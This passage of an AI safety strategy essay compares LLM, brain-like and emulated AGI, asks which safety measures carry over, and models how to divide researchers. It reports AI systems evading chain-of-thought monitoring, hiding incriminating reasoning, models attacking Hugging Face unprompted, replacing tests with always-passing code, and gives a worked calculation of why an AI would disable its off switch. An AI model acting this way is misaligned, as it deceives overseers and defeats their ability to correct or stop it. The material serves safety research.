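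The author also suspects that research on drives is safe partly because it avoids the central questions about intelligence, and that it will fail for the same reason. For example, it might not explain whether a mind would keep its values as it examined and changed itself. Byrnes thinks it is too much to ask for such an explanation. He argues that each generation hands the world to the next without being able to predict what it will do, and he would settle for an AGI with a good disposition. The author replies that people can expect their descendants to share human values because their descendants are human, whereas an AGI would be a new kind of mind.

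The underlying disagreement is about how much time to give up for progress on alignment. Using deliberately rough numbers, the author would not shorten a 30-year pause in AI development to 28 years for an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten years. If each extra year before AGI raises the chance of solving alignment by one percentage point, losing two years lowers it by 2 points in exchange for a gain of 0.1. But if a connectomics project brought AGI forward by only two weeks, the loss would be about 0.04 points, and the same gain would be worth having. Byrnes thinks the loss of time would be small and that researchers would be fairly likely to learn something important about alignment from the project.

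Timing is a problem for Byrnes's case. He has in mind a basic human connectome around 2040, or after 2050 with less generous funding, and researchers would need more years to interpret it. If AGI arrives before then, the map will be too late to help. Byrnes puts the chance that superintelligence is more than 20 years away at less than 50%, but not much less. He argues that work this slow has to start now to be ready at all.

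### Five stars and minus five

At the end of his series, Byrnes lists research programmes and gives them up to five stars. In the version he revised in January 2026, he gives five stars to reverse-engineering human social instincts. He wants neuroscientists to find the circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that produce these instincts, and to work out what activates each circuit and what it does. He gives three stars to checking whether his own claims about neuroscience are true, and minus five stars to working out the details of the brain's learning algorithms.

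The order of discovery explains the difference. If neuroscientists understand the cortex first, developers could have an AGI-capable algorithm without knowing how to make it compassionate. Emulation would have the same problem. An emulated person with a working cortex and the wrong innate drives might be as clever as the original, but would lack what made the original safe.

Byrnes expects this order by default. He says almost all of the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. He estimates that neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how rewards change what an animal does, and practically none directly on how the brain determines what counts as a reward. He also thinks the cortex is easier to understand because it is more uniform.

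He mainly wants more time for safety research. He doesn't want to delay research on the cortex in order to help LLMs win, since he isn't sure which kind of AGI would be worse.

Funders can easily act on the five-star rating by paying for neglected work, but the minus five is harder to act on. Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate people who experiment with small models and publish the results that the idea isn't worth discussing. The essay presents a more hopeful view, in which treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay dangerous research considerably, though not forever. Individual neuroscientists and funders can still choose what to study or fund, but they can't stop others from studying the cortex.

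### The case for nanoscale probes

Eth would speed up the nanoscale probes that he thinks emulation needs. He imagines them recording from every neuron in a large circuit at once and detecting some of the chemical signals. He thinks that much of the brain's information processing happens inside cells and synapses, and that researchers have to observe it in living tissue rather than in slices of a dead brain. He argues that better probes would favour emulation over neuromorphic AI, which depends less on such details.

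Research that speeds up emulation more than neuromorphic AI may still not make emulation come first. Suppose that without probes, neuromorphic AI would take 20 years and emulation 50, and that with probes, they would take 15 and 25. Neuromorphic AI would still come first, and people would have five fewer years to prepare for it.

Readers of Eth's paper also questioned whether emulation needs the probes. One suggested an artificial extension of the cortex that would gradually take over as a person's brain aged. Eth replied that building it would require a very detailed understanding of how the brain processes information, and probably nanotechnology anyway. Another reader argued that existing methods, such as microscopy and genetic sequencing, are usually more practical for studying very small things. If that is true of the brain, probes have no special connection with emulation.

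The most serious problem is that good enough probes might let researchers watch individual connections change throughout a living brain. That would remove one of the main obstacles to working out how the cortex learns. By Byrnes's standards, the probes would therefore be more dangerous than a connectome, which shows the connections at only one moment. Neuroscientists could use the probes to study the hypothalamus instead, but the same devices would probably work in the cortex.

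The table compares these kinds of research by what they would reveal about competence (how a brain learns and solves problems) and about motives.

| Research | What it would reveal about competence | What it would reveal about motives | Who favours or opposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out how the cortex learns | A great deal | Very little | Flourish and Astera Neuro are pursuing it. Byrnes gives it minus five stars, and the essay's author also opposes it. |
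| Reverse-engineering human social instincts | Little, if Byrnes is right about the brain | A great deal | Byrnes gives it five stars. The essay's author thinks work on an AGI's rewards is probably safe but unlikely to succeed. |
| Mapping whole brains | Mostly what one brain has learned; perhaps some clues to how it learned | Which circuits to study, but not what each one does | Byrnes favours it. The essay's author is doubtful. |
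| Projects that aim at whole brain emulation | Probably a great deal, even if they fail | Much less, unless researchers also study the drives | Schons and the Foresight Institute favour it, and Eth does on conditions. Bostrom is wary, Byrnes is mostly opposed, and the essay's author is opposed. |
| Nanoscale probes | Possibly a great deal, including how connections change | Possibly a great deal, if researchers use them in the hypothalamus and brainstem | Eth favours them. Some of his readers doubt that emulation needs them. |

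## Which safety measures carry over from one kind of AGI to another

Developers designed most of today's safety methods for LLMs. If a brain-like AGI or an emulation overtook LLMs, some of these methods would still work, and others would fail because they rely on something the new system lacks.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) expects many safety measures for LLMs to fail on brain-like AGI. He thinks brain-like AGI will have more in common with the game-playing program MuZero than with LLMs, and he considers MuZero and LLMs "wildly different from an alignment perspective". A commenter on the essay, apparently the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, accepts that the two may differ a lot but expects many or most of the techniques he thinks about to transfer, including interpretability (examining a system's internal workings) and training on human feedback.

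### Training on human text and feedback

Much of an LLM's good behaviour comes from training it on human writing and then on people's ratings of its answers. Byrnes argues that this works because LLMs get most of their competence by imitation.

Training turns what an LLM reads directly into what it writes. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and says that nothing like it happens in a brain. A child who listens to her mother learns to predict sounds, but to speak she has to send commands to her own mouth, and she copies her mother only if she wants to. People are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does.

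An LLM that imitates human behaviour picks up human habits, including ordinary decency. A brain-like AGI would choose actions as part of a plan, and it would like the plan because of its past and present rewards. If it watched people being kind, it would learn that people are kind, but this would give it no reason to be kind itself.

To illustrate how much of LLMs' ability comes from imitation, Byrnes gives partly made-up odds that a model will produce a difficult mathematical proof. An untrained model has a chance of 10^−50. Imitating text raises this to 0.1%, human feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. Measured in powers of ten, imitation provides about 95% of the improvement. But this measure favours whichever stage comes first, because random output almost never proves anything. The later stages still make success 300 times more likely.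 They might also change the model's goals, even if they add little to its knowledge.

Human feedback has a limited job in this process. Developers often train the model to maximise something like:

score = approval − penalty × distance from the original model

When an LLM is trained on approval ratings, a penalty for distance from the human-like behaviour it has already learned helps keep it close to that behaviour. Suppose a sensible answer gets 8 for approval at a distance of 1, and a bizarre answer that exploits the rating system gets 10 at a distance of 5. With a penalty of 1 per unit of distance, the sensible answer scores higher, 7 to 5. With a penalty of 0.2, the bizarre one scores higher, 9 to 7.8. A brain-like AGI would begin with random behaviour, so penalising distance from its starting point would only keep it incompetent. Without the penalty, Byrnes expects it to exploit the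 rating system far more capably than today's LLMs do.

The best evidence against Byrnes comes from LLMs trained heavily by reinforcement learning. He expects this training to make models more deceptive, because it rewards success by any means. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. The host of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* was also surprised that Claude Code had become so capable while staying friendly and open to correction.

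This suggests that developers can add a lot of reinforcement learning without losing all the benefits of imitation. It doesn't show how much they can add, since OpenAI also improved the earlier training data and the way it graded answers. Astra's reasoning is also less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, so if the flags depended on that reasoning, they may have missed more of Astra's misbehavior.

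Byrnes writes that reinforcement learning may come to dominate LLMs, and that people should then worry more about them. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* expects this to happen but sees an advantage, because developers could test safety methods on intermediate systems before they had a complete AGI, although the final step would still be dangerous. That is a good reason to study LLMs trained heavily with reinforcement learning, even if AGI turns out to be brain-like. But a system that never learned by imitation would have no human habits for feedback to preserve.

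### Reading the model's reasoning

Developers also monitor an LLM's chain of thought, the text it writes as it works through a problem. Reading it was one of the few ways investigators could piece together what happened in July 2026, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. The method depends on the model doing its important reasoning in text and not leaving out the incriminating parts.

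Neither assumption is entirely safe, even for LLMs. OpenAI says Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's because Astra has more control over what it writes. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid its reasoning inside unrelated text, but concluded that developers need auditing methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

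Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* that Astra does some of its reasoning by passing work through the same layers several times without writing any text in between. Studies have found that models using this technique can match ordinary models with 50% to 90% less computing power, so other companies have a strong reason to use it more. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. He thought monitoring might get harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to the architecture.

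A brain-like AGI would not need to think in words. Its builders could ask it to explain its plans, but it would choose its answer, like any other action, according to what it expected to gain. An emulated person could also think without speaking.

### Examining and supervising a system that keeps learning

Byrnes has doubts about interpretability partly because researchers would have to examine millions of changing entries in a brain-like AGI. People might also never understand some of what it had learned, such as the unspoken tricks of a charismatic salesperson. And a company that kept pausing its AGI to look again might lose to a more careless competitor.

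AI could make it easier to examine so many entries and keep up with the changes. Agents cost $4 an hour in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes an hour to examine each of a million entries, and that 1% of the entries change every day. The first survey would cost $4 million, and keeping up with the changes would cost another $40,000 a day. A large company could afford this, but a small team probably couldn't. Somebody would also have to check that the agents had understood what they found.

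Greenblatt is therefore partly right about interpretability. Tools that locate concepts in an LLM could be adapted for a brain-like AGI, and the evidence that different systems represent the world in roughly similar ways makes this more likely to work. But researchers would have to inspect the system repeatedly, because they couldn't trust one result for years.

Continual learning also makes it harder for weaker, trusted AIs to supervise stronger ones. Byrnes imagines an AGI that has spent six months building a company. A supervisor that checked one decision in 1,000 would lack the knowledge behind that decision and would have to go through most of the project to catch up. Learning the same new ideas might also change the supervisor's motives.

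The supervisor could avoid the first problem by following the project from the start. OpenAI already monitors Astra whenever outside customers let it use tools, although this takes a lot of computing power. Following the project would not stop the supervisor's motives from changing, and Byrnes doesn't know how to make even a weak brain-like AGI trustworthy enough for the job.

### Designing the reward function

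Any system that learns from rewards may find ways to earn them that its designers didn't intend. A program that played Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. An LLM rewarded for passing software tests could replace them with code that always reports success. Research on rewards that are harder to exploit would therefore help with both LLMs and brain-like AGI.

A good reward function would help brain-like AGI more than other kinds, because rewards would shape all of its behaviour. Byrnes thinks the part of the human reward function behind compassion and respect for norms could be written in dozens or hundreds of lines of readable code, but nobody knows what those lines are. He also thinks the rewards have to depend on what the system is thinking. If they depend only on its behaviour, they can't distinguish an AGI that avoids doing bad things from one that avoids getting caught.

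Developers usually train an LLM and then release it, so they worry about how it will behave in situations its training didn't cover. This would matter less for a brain-like AGI, which would keep receiving rewards while in use and so could learn from most mistakes. *Foom & Doom 2* describes two exceptions. Learning comes too late for an irreversible action, such as the AGI permanently editing its own reward function. It also can't correct beliefs about something the AGI deliberately avoids, as people avoid a drug because they don't want to become addicted. Testers who reused their methods for LLMs might spend too little time on these cases. And if the reward function were wrong, more learning would only reinforce the wrong goals.

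An emulation would have the drives of the brain it was copied from, so its makers would need to design a reward function only if they wanted to change those drives.

### Rules based on training compute

Some laws use the number of operations used to train a model, known as training compute, to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10^26. Both laws could miss a design that learned much more efficiently than LLMs.

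Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be such a design. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming computer from January 2023 could run, at human speed, an AGI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann.

1. The brain sets an upper limit. Signals cross its synapses at most about 10^14 times a second, and he allows one operation for each. The graphics card in the gaming computer can do 8.3 × 10^13 operations a second.
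2. A program that used the brain's methods directly would need far less than this, perhaps a hundredth as much. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but it would take far longer if it had to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator.
3. Training would also be cheap. Raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of her work.

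Even without the saving in step 2, twenty years at 10^14 operations a second comes to about 6 × 10^22 operations, or about 1/160 of the EU threshold. The table shows how the total changes with other assumptions.

| Assumption | Operations needed for training |
|---|---|
| 20 years at Byrnes's 10^14 operations a second | 6 × 10^22 |
| 20 years at Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 | 6 × 10^23 |
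| 20 years at 3 × 10^17, the median forecast on Metaculus when Byrnes wrote | 2 × 10^26 |
| Byrnes's 10^14, but with training that costs 300 million times as much as a year's work | About 10^30 |

The last row reflects Holden Karnofsky's claim, apparently based on LLMs, that training might take several hundred million times as much compute as a year's work by the trained system. Byrnes has no good explanation for why this ratio differs so much between brains and LLMs. He attributes the difference to their algorithms, but his case that training would take little compute rests largely on the example of the brain.

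He also lists several ways he could be wrong. Researchers might miss one of the brain's efficient tricks and make up for it with more computing power. He may also have underestimated how much memory is needed. He first thought an adult brain stored no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, but raised the limit to 100 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* added that graphics cards reach their top speed only on dense blocks of numbers, whereas signals in the brain are sparse.

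Byrnes's estimate also assumes that people have spent about three years improving the algorithm, so the first brain-like AGI might be inefficient enough to exceed the thresholds. But in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects developers to make the algorithm efficient before it seems important, since nobody wants to wait a year for a result they could have in weeks.

Byrnes's estimate could be 100 times too low and a brain-like AGI would still fall below the EU AI Act's threshold. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but a limit of 6 × 10^22 operations would also cover many ordinary models, since training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 in 2020. The European Commission can also designate a less heavily trained model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, but officials would first have to know about it. The Act largely exempts research done before a model goes on the market, and Byrnes expects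 the danger to appear during that research.

A rule about training compute might not cover emulations, because their makers copy what a person has learned instead of training a new system. But emulations would still be hard to hide, because running just one might take 10,000 chips or more.

### Measures that need warning time

Capability tests, incident reporting, liability and security can apply to any design, but they work best when people have time to notice a problem and respond.

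Byrnes thinks a new design could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in two years at most, and possibly in a single training run. An LLM gets a quick start by imitating people, whereas a brain-like AGI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did at chess. Byrnes expects reaching human level to be hard and going from there to superintelligence to be easy, taking perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in two years. AI 2027, a scenario based on LLMs, estimates that the same progress would take millions of person-years.

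If he is right, each of these measures would have problems:

- Capability tests might miss what a system could soon learn. It might fail a test on Monday and work out the answer by Friday. Testers would have to give it unfamiliar problems and time to study them, and repeat the tests as it learned.
- Incident reports require incidents. Byrnes doesn't expect developers to release a brain-like AGI before it becomes superintelligent, so there might be no accidents among customers to report. The reporting duties for advanced general-purpose models in the EU and California also depend largely on the compute thresholds.
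- Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, but a small team could not pay for a catastrophe. It would work better if smaller accidents came first and led to lawsuits.
- Security would have to protect the algorithm as well as the trained system, because other developers could use the algorithm to build their own AGI. An employee might be able to remember its main idea. At one gigabyte a second, a thief could copy a 100-gigabyte system in under two minutes, while an emulation of three petabytes would take about five weeks.

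A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects a slower take-off, and Greenblatt points out that a worse version of a new design should come before a full AGI. Paul Christiano's work suggests that developers could use speed, size and large numbers of copies to make up for a system's weaknesses before it reached human level. Progress beyond human level would then be more gradual, because these advantages would already be in use.

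Byrnes replies that gradual progress requires some obstacle that slows developers down without stopping them, and he can't think of one. That is only weak evidence that there would be none, since nobody knows the algorithm, so his two-year limit is a scenario to prepare for rather than a reason to give up on these measures. Even if he is right, governments could set up testing teams and reporting rules in advance.

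### Arguments meant to hold for any design

Some arguments about AI risk don't depend on a particular design. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with goals would tend to develop certain "basic drives", such as protecting themselves, acquiring resources and keeping their goals unchanged. Bostrom later made a similar argument that certain intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals, an idea called instrumental convergence.

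Suppose a system has a 90% chance of achieving its goal if it keeps running and a 10% chance if somebody shuts it down. If the chance of a shutdown is 20%, its overall chance of success is:

(0.8 × 90%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 74%

If an AGI can disable its off switch without any other consequences, doing so raises its chance of achieving its goal to 90%. This gives it a reason to disable the switch whether the goal is to cure a disease or make paperclips. The calculation doesn't depend on neurons, text or training, so it applies equally to an LLM, a brain-like AGI or an emulated person.

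But the calculation assumes that the system cares only about the final result. Suppose it also dislikes disobeying its supervisors as much as it would dislike a 30-percentage-point drop in its chance of success. Disabling the switch would now be worth only 60, so the system would leave the switch alone.

Byrnes thinks an AGI could have this mixture, as people do. He expects any powerful AGI to care somewhat about distant results, since a system that didn't would achieve little. But it could also care about what happens along the way. In his example, an AI that wants someone to end up with power might imprison her, seize power for itself and hand it to her later. An AI that wants her to keep power throughout would presumably let her correct it.

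Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* objects that such preferences may not last. An AI that dislikes committing murder might build a successor without that dislike, whereas an AI that wants more people to live would want its successor to share that goal. Byrnes isn't sure, but he thinks a sense of responsibility might extend to successors, since someone who builds a robot to kill a friend is still a bad friend.

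These arguments give planners a good reason to test every design for attempts to avoid shutdown, gather resources or resist changes to its goals. But the arguments are not enough to work out how much weight a particular system gives to distant results, when it will become capable enough to be dangerous, or how to give it preferences that restrain it. For that, a planner has to know something about the system's design.

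The table rates how well each measure would carry over from today's LLMs.

| Measure | LLM-based AGI | Brain-like AGI | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human text and feedback | Partly: reinforcement learning may weaken the habits it learned by imitation. | Does not: it would start with no human habits to preserve. | Does not: it would get its habits from the person copied. |
| Reading written reasoning | Partly: some reasoning may be hidden or never become text. | Does not: it would not need to think in text. | Does not: it could think silently. |
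| Interpretability | Carries over: researchers could use similar tools on similar networks. | Partly: the tools might find concepts, but these would keep changing. | Partly: researchers could inspect every simulated neuron but might not understand what they saw. |
| Supervision by other AIs | Partly: the supervisors would have to be trustworthy and capable enough. | Partly: they would also have to keep up with everything it learned. | Partly: they could watch its actions, but it would also keep learning. |
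| Reward-function design | Carries over: badly designed rewards already cause cheating. | Carries over: rewards would matter even more. | Does not: its drives would come from the person copied, unless its makers changed them. |
| Training-compute thresholds | Carries over: it would probably need a great deal of training. | Does not: if Byrnes is roughly right, it would fall far below them. | Does not: its makers would copy a brain instead of training a system. |
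| Capability tests | Carries over: testers could extend the tests they already use. | Partly: it might soon learn to do what it had failed to do. | Partly: tests for people would help, but not with abilities its makers had enhanced. |
| Incident reporting and liability | Carries over: widespread use would reveal problems. | Partly: there might be few incidents before a catastrophe. | Partly: courts would have to decide who was responsible for an emulated person's actions. |
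| Security | Carries over: developers already protect their models from theft. | Partly: a short algorithm could leak more easily than a large model. | Carries over: its size would make it slow to steal. |

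## How to divide safety work between the possibilities

Byrnes thinks the exact probability of each kind of AGI hardly matters if people plan to prepare for all of them anyway. This would be useful if true, because nobody can defend an exact probability. His claim holds up well if safety work on one kind of AGI is useless for the others, but it fails if even a small part of that work helps with them.

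### Where the next researcher should go

A simple model, with numbers that are only for illustration, makes this easier to see. Suppose AGI has a 95% chance of growing out of LLMs and a 5% chance of being brain-like, and a failure would be equally bad in either case. The value of the safety work on each possibility is:

value = probability × ln(number of people working on it)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so every doubling of the workforce adds the same amount. Going from 10 people to 20 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Owen Cotton-Barratt argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that this is roughly right when people have very little idea how hard a problem is. If it might take ten years of work or ten thousand, each doubling of effort has a similar chance of being the one that solves it.

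The value one more person adds is then roughly the probability of that kind of AGI divided by the number of people already working on it. If 1,000 people work on LLM-based AGI, another adds 0.95/1,000, or 0.00095. If 10 people work on brain-like AGI, another adds 0.05/10, or 0.005. The next person would therefore do about five times as much good working on brain-like AGI, even though it is 19 times less likely. They would do more good there unless the probability of brain-like AGI were below about 1%.

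So far, Byrnes is right. Someone who thinks brain-like AGI is 5% likely and someone who thinks it is 50% likely would assign the next researcher to the same kind of safety work.

But suppose 10% of the work on LLMs would also help with brain-like AGI. Brain-like AGI then already has the equivalent of 110 people working on its safety, and one more adds only 0.05/110, or about 0.00045. Another person on LLMs adds about 0.001, including a little help with brain-like AGI, so LLM work is now the better choice.

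The two choices are equally good when the share of LLM work that carries over is:

break-even share = probability of brain-like AGI − probability of LLM-based AGI × (people on brain-like AGI / people on LLMs)

With these numbers, the break-even share is 5% − (95% × 1%), or about 4%. When very few people work on brain-like AGI, the last term is close to zero, so the break-even share is close to the probability of brain-like AGI. A rough rule is therefore that the next person should work on brain-like AGI if its probability is higher than the share of LLM work that would carry over to it.

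This makes the probability of brain-like AGI important again. If a fifth of LLM safety work carried over, someone who thought brain-like AGI was 5% likely would assign the next person to LLMs, while someone who thought it was 50% likely would assign them to brain-like AGI. Byrnes can ignore the exact figure because he expects very little to carry over, but Greenblatt expects much more. If half of LLM safety work carried over, even a 40% chance of brain-like AGI would not justify moving the next person off LLMs.

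Nobody has measured how much safety work on LLMs carries over to other AGI designs, and it varies a great deal from one kind of work to another. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two lines of defence: training and overseeing a model so that it is aligned, and security measures, such as monitoring and access control, that can limit the harm even if it isn't. Someone who wants to work on LLMs but is worried about other designs could choose the second, since access controls depend less on how a system learned its goals.

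### The numbers of people now

The real imbalance seems even greater than in the example. Arb Research, a consultancy, estimates in its third annual review of technical AI safety that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time people work on iterative alignment, which means adjusting trained LLMs so they behave better. The review's data table lists one to five people working on brain-like AGI safety.

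These figures are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and say the 500 is true "in some sense". They also count other kinds of LLM safety work separately, so the full imbalance is probably larger. Byrnes thinks funding is similarly skewed. He cites a total of about $150 million a year for AGI safety and thinks well under 1% of it goes to technical alignment research unrelated to LLMs.

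The table compares the example with these headcounts, taking three as the number for brain-like AGI. The probabilities are still 95% and 5%.

| People on LLMs / on brain-like AGI | Share of LLM work that carries over | Value of one more person on LLMs | Value of one more person on brain-like AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 10 | None | 0.00095 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 / 10 | 10% | 0.0010 | 0.00045 |
| 500 / 3 | None | 0.0019 | 0.017 |
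| 500 / 3 | 10% | 0.0020 | 0.00094 |

With the real headcounts, if no safety work carried over between the two possibilities, the next person should work on brain-like AGI as long as its probability is above about 0.6%. At a probability of 5%, this is still the better choice if less than 4.4% of the work carries over, so better headcounts would probably not change the decision, but better evidence on what carries over might.

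### How large the smaller field should be

For a funder dividing the whole field, the probability of brain-like AGI matters even if nothing carries over. In this model, if nothing does, the best share of people to put on brain-like AGI equals its probability. If some of the LLM work carries over, the best share is lower.

| Probability of brain-like AGI | Nothing carries over | 10% carries over | 30% carries over |
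|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 0% |
| 60% | 60% | 56% | 43% |

In the top left-hand case, about 25 of the 503 people would work on brain-like AGI, eight times as many as now. In the bottom left-hand case, about 300 would. Two funders who both wanted to cover every kind of AGI could therefore disagree about how to assign hundreds of people because they used different probabilities.

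Cotton-Barratt warns that the results of models like this depend heavily on the logarithm. If value grew with the square root of the number of people instead, large fields would be at less of a disadvantage. With 500 people on LLMs, three on brain-like AGI and nothing carried over between the two, the next person should work on brain-like AGI only if it was at least 7% likely, compared with 0.6% under the logarithm.

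The model also treats people as interchangeable. With 10% carried over and the real headcounts, work on LLMs is about twice as valuable at the margin as work on brain-like AGI. A neuroscientist should still work on brain-like AGI if they would get three times as much done there.

A field of three people also can't grow to 25 quickly. Research fellowships were expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, but experienced researchers who can supervise them are scarce throughout AI safety. The first few people to join the work on brain-like AGI would ideally be able to work with little supervision and then train others.

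Unlikely possibilities may also stay neglected because people don't want to look foolish. Cotton-Barratt points out that it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will very probably look like a waste afterwards. If brain-like AGI is 5% likely, researchers who prepare for it have a 95% chance of preparing for something that doesn't happen. Funders who want such work will have to judge it by whether it was a sensible bet when it began.

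### Dividing brain-like AGI by route

So far the model has a single figure for the chance of brain-like AGI, 5%. Suppose this consists of a 3% chance that builders copy the methods from the brain and a 2% chance that they invent them independently. The split affects the plan only if some project is worth more under one route than the other.

A secure sandbox, a sealed environment in which an immature AGI could learn without getting onto the internet, is worth about the same whether AGI is copied from the brain or invented independently. If it is worth 10 in either case, its expected value is (3% × 10) + (2% × 10), or 0.5, and swapping the two probabilities wouldn't change that. Research on reward functions is also worth about the same in both cases. Byrnes gives sandbox research three stars out of five and reward function research four.

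An agreement between neuroscience laboratories to hold back details of how the cortex learns might be worth 20 if AGI builders need those details, but it would be worth nothing if they find the methods without neuroscience. Its expected value is 3% × 20, or 0.6, which is higher than the sandbox's. If the probabilities were reversed, its expected value would be 0.4, and the sandbox would be better.

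Research on human social instincts falls in between. Independent inventors could use a published account of sympathy, but builders who had studied the brain might find it easier to apply. If it is worth 12 to those builders and 8 to independent inventors, its expected value is 0.52, or 0.48 with the probabilities reversed. A planner can therefore decide whether to fund it without spending long on which route is more likely.

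The route to AGI matters most for projects that try to warn, persuade or advise its builders before they succeed. The people running them need to know whether to talk to neuroscientists or machine-learning engineers.

### When the work has to start

The headcounts above are for a single year. The relevant quantity in Cotton-Barratt's model is the total work people will do before they need the answer, which depends on when AGI arrives.

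Suppose LLM-based AGI is three years away and brain-like AGI is 15 years away, and both safety fields grow by 20% a year, which is about how fast technical AI safety has been growing. By the time each kind of AGI arrives, people will have done about 1,820 years of safety work on LLMs and 216 on brain-like AGI. With the same 95% and 5%, an extra year of work is worth 0.00052 on LLMs and 0.00023 on brain-like AGI. The extra year is now worth more on LLMs, even though no work carries over between the two problems, because others will have time to work on brain-like AGI later.

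If brain-like AGI also arrived in three years, people would have done only about 11 years of work on it, and an extra year would be worth 0.0046, about 20 times as much as in the 15-year case. The most neglected possibility is therefore a brain-like AGI that arrives soon.

Cotton-Barratt applied his model to AI that arrived within 20 years of 2015 ("soon") and AI that arrived in the 50 years after that ("later"). He compared the value of work on the two by multiplying three ratios:

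soon / later = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × (total work on later AI / total work on soon AI)

The ratio of relevance accounts for people's clearer view of what will be useful in the near future. He collected estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and multiplying the medians gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3. By these estimates, an extra unit of work on the less likely possibility was worth about three times as much as one on the more likely possibility.

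He then tried a second model, in which work done today attracts more work later. If somebody increases the total effort on a problem by 1% now, it stays 1% higher from then on. The value of work then depends on how likely the AI is and how little work people have done on it so far, not on how far away it is. The medians gave 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work for later AI was about one and a half times as valuable. He meant the two models to err in opposite directions, and expected the truth to lie between them.

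The estimates varied so much that combining the lowest figures in the first model gives a ratio of 0.12, while combining the highest gives 153. The probabilities are also out of date, since almost everyone he had in mind thought AI was much more likely to come later. His strongest conclusion was that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good project on one would often beat a typical project on the other.

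In 2015 the near possibility was also the neglected one, so urgency and neglect both favoured working on it. Today the near possibility is LLM-based AGI, which gets almost all the work, so urgency favours working on it while neglect favours working on brain-like AGI. If brain-like AGI is some way off, the second model suggests concentrating on work that brings in more people, such as training supervisors and describing open problems clearly enough for newcomers to start on them.

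### What can wait

In 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord recommended that people working on existential risk spend the next decade mainly on choosing a direction, improving their skills and helping the field grow. That decade is over, so his advice now supports direct work on the safety of LLM-based AGI. The field of brain-like AGI safety is still so small that his advice for that decade may still apply to it.

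One of Ord's considerations is serial depth, the number of steps that people have to take one after another. To put human sympathy into an AGI, researchers might have to find the relevant circuits, work out what they do, write an equivalent reward function and test it. If each step takes four years, the whole job takes 16, and hiring ten times as many people in the last five years won't get it done in time. The same is true of brain mapping. Researchers who want to do such projects have to start them before they know whether AGI will be brain-like.

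Other work becomes easier with time. Nobody can write good capability tests for a design without knowing what it takes in and what it does, so a planner could leave the details of those tests until there is a system to look at.

Waiting also saves money if the work turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose a project on brain-like AGI costs 10, and would be worth 300 if brain-like AGI arrived and the project had started now. After a three-year delay it would be worth only 200, but by then people would know whether they needed it. With a 5% chance of brain-like AGI:

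- Starting now is worth (5% × 300) − 10 = 5.
- Waiting is worth 5% × (200 − 10) = 9.5, because people pay for the project only if they need it.

Waiting is better here, but if the delay reduced the project's value to 50, waiting would be worth 2 and starting now would be better.

The case for waiting depends on getting a clear warning. If people noticed the warning early enough only half the time, waiting would be worth 4.75, slightly less than starting at once. If Byrnes is right, people would have at most two years' warning of brain-like AGI. He also harshly criticizes people who refuse to prepare for a catastrophe until they are more than 99.9% confident that it will happen.

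Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that funders should probably be spending more now. Leaving the work to richer funders later is risky because the money may not be there. The paper notes that funding from effective altruists grew by about 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, but one of the funders it names as crucial, the FTX Foundation, collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022.

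### The case for concentrating on one possibility

Some people would object to dividing the work at all, because a problem might need a minimum amount of effort before anyone makes useful progress. If making each kind of AGI safe took 400 people and only 500 were available, dividing them equally would solve neither problem, while putting everyone on LLMs would cover 95% of the possibilities.

This would be a good argument if people knew roughly how much effort each problem needs, but they don't, which is why Cotton-Barratt uses a logarithm. A problem that might need 400 people might also need only 20, in which case a small team working on brain-like AGI could solve it.

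A better argument is that the stakes differ. If a safe LLM-based AGI came first and took over the remaining safety research, work on LLMs would help in both cases, even if none of its methods carried over. The model can represent this as a higher carry-over, and an increase of only a few percentage points is enough to change which area the next person should work on.

Having little time is also a reason to concentrate safety work on fewer possibilities. Cotton-Barratt suggests that if AI is coming soon, researchers may have to make assumptions about what kind it will be in order to solve at least some cases. With more time, they could look for a more comprehensive approach.

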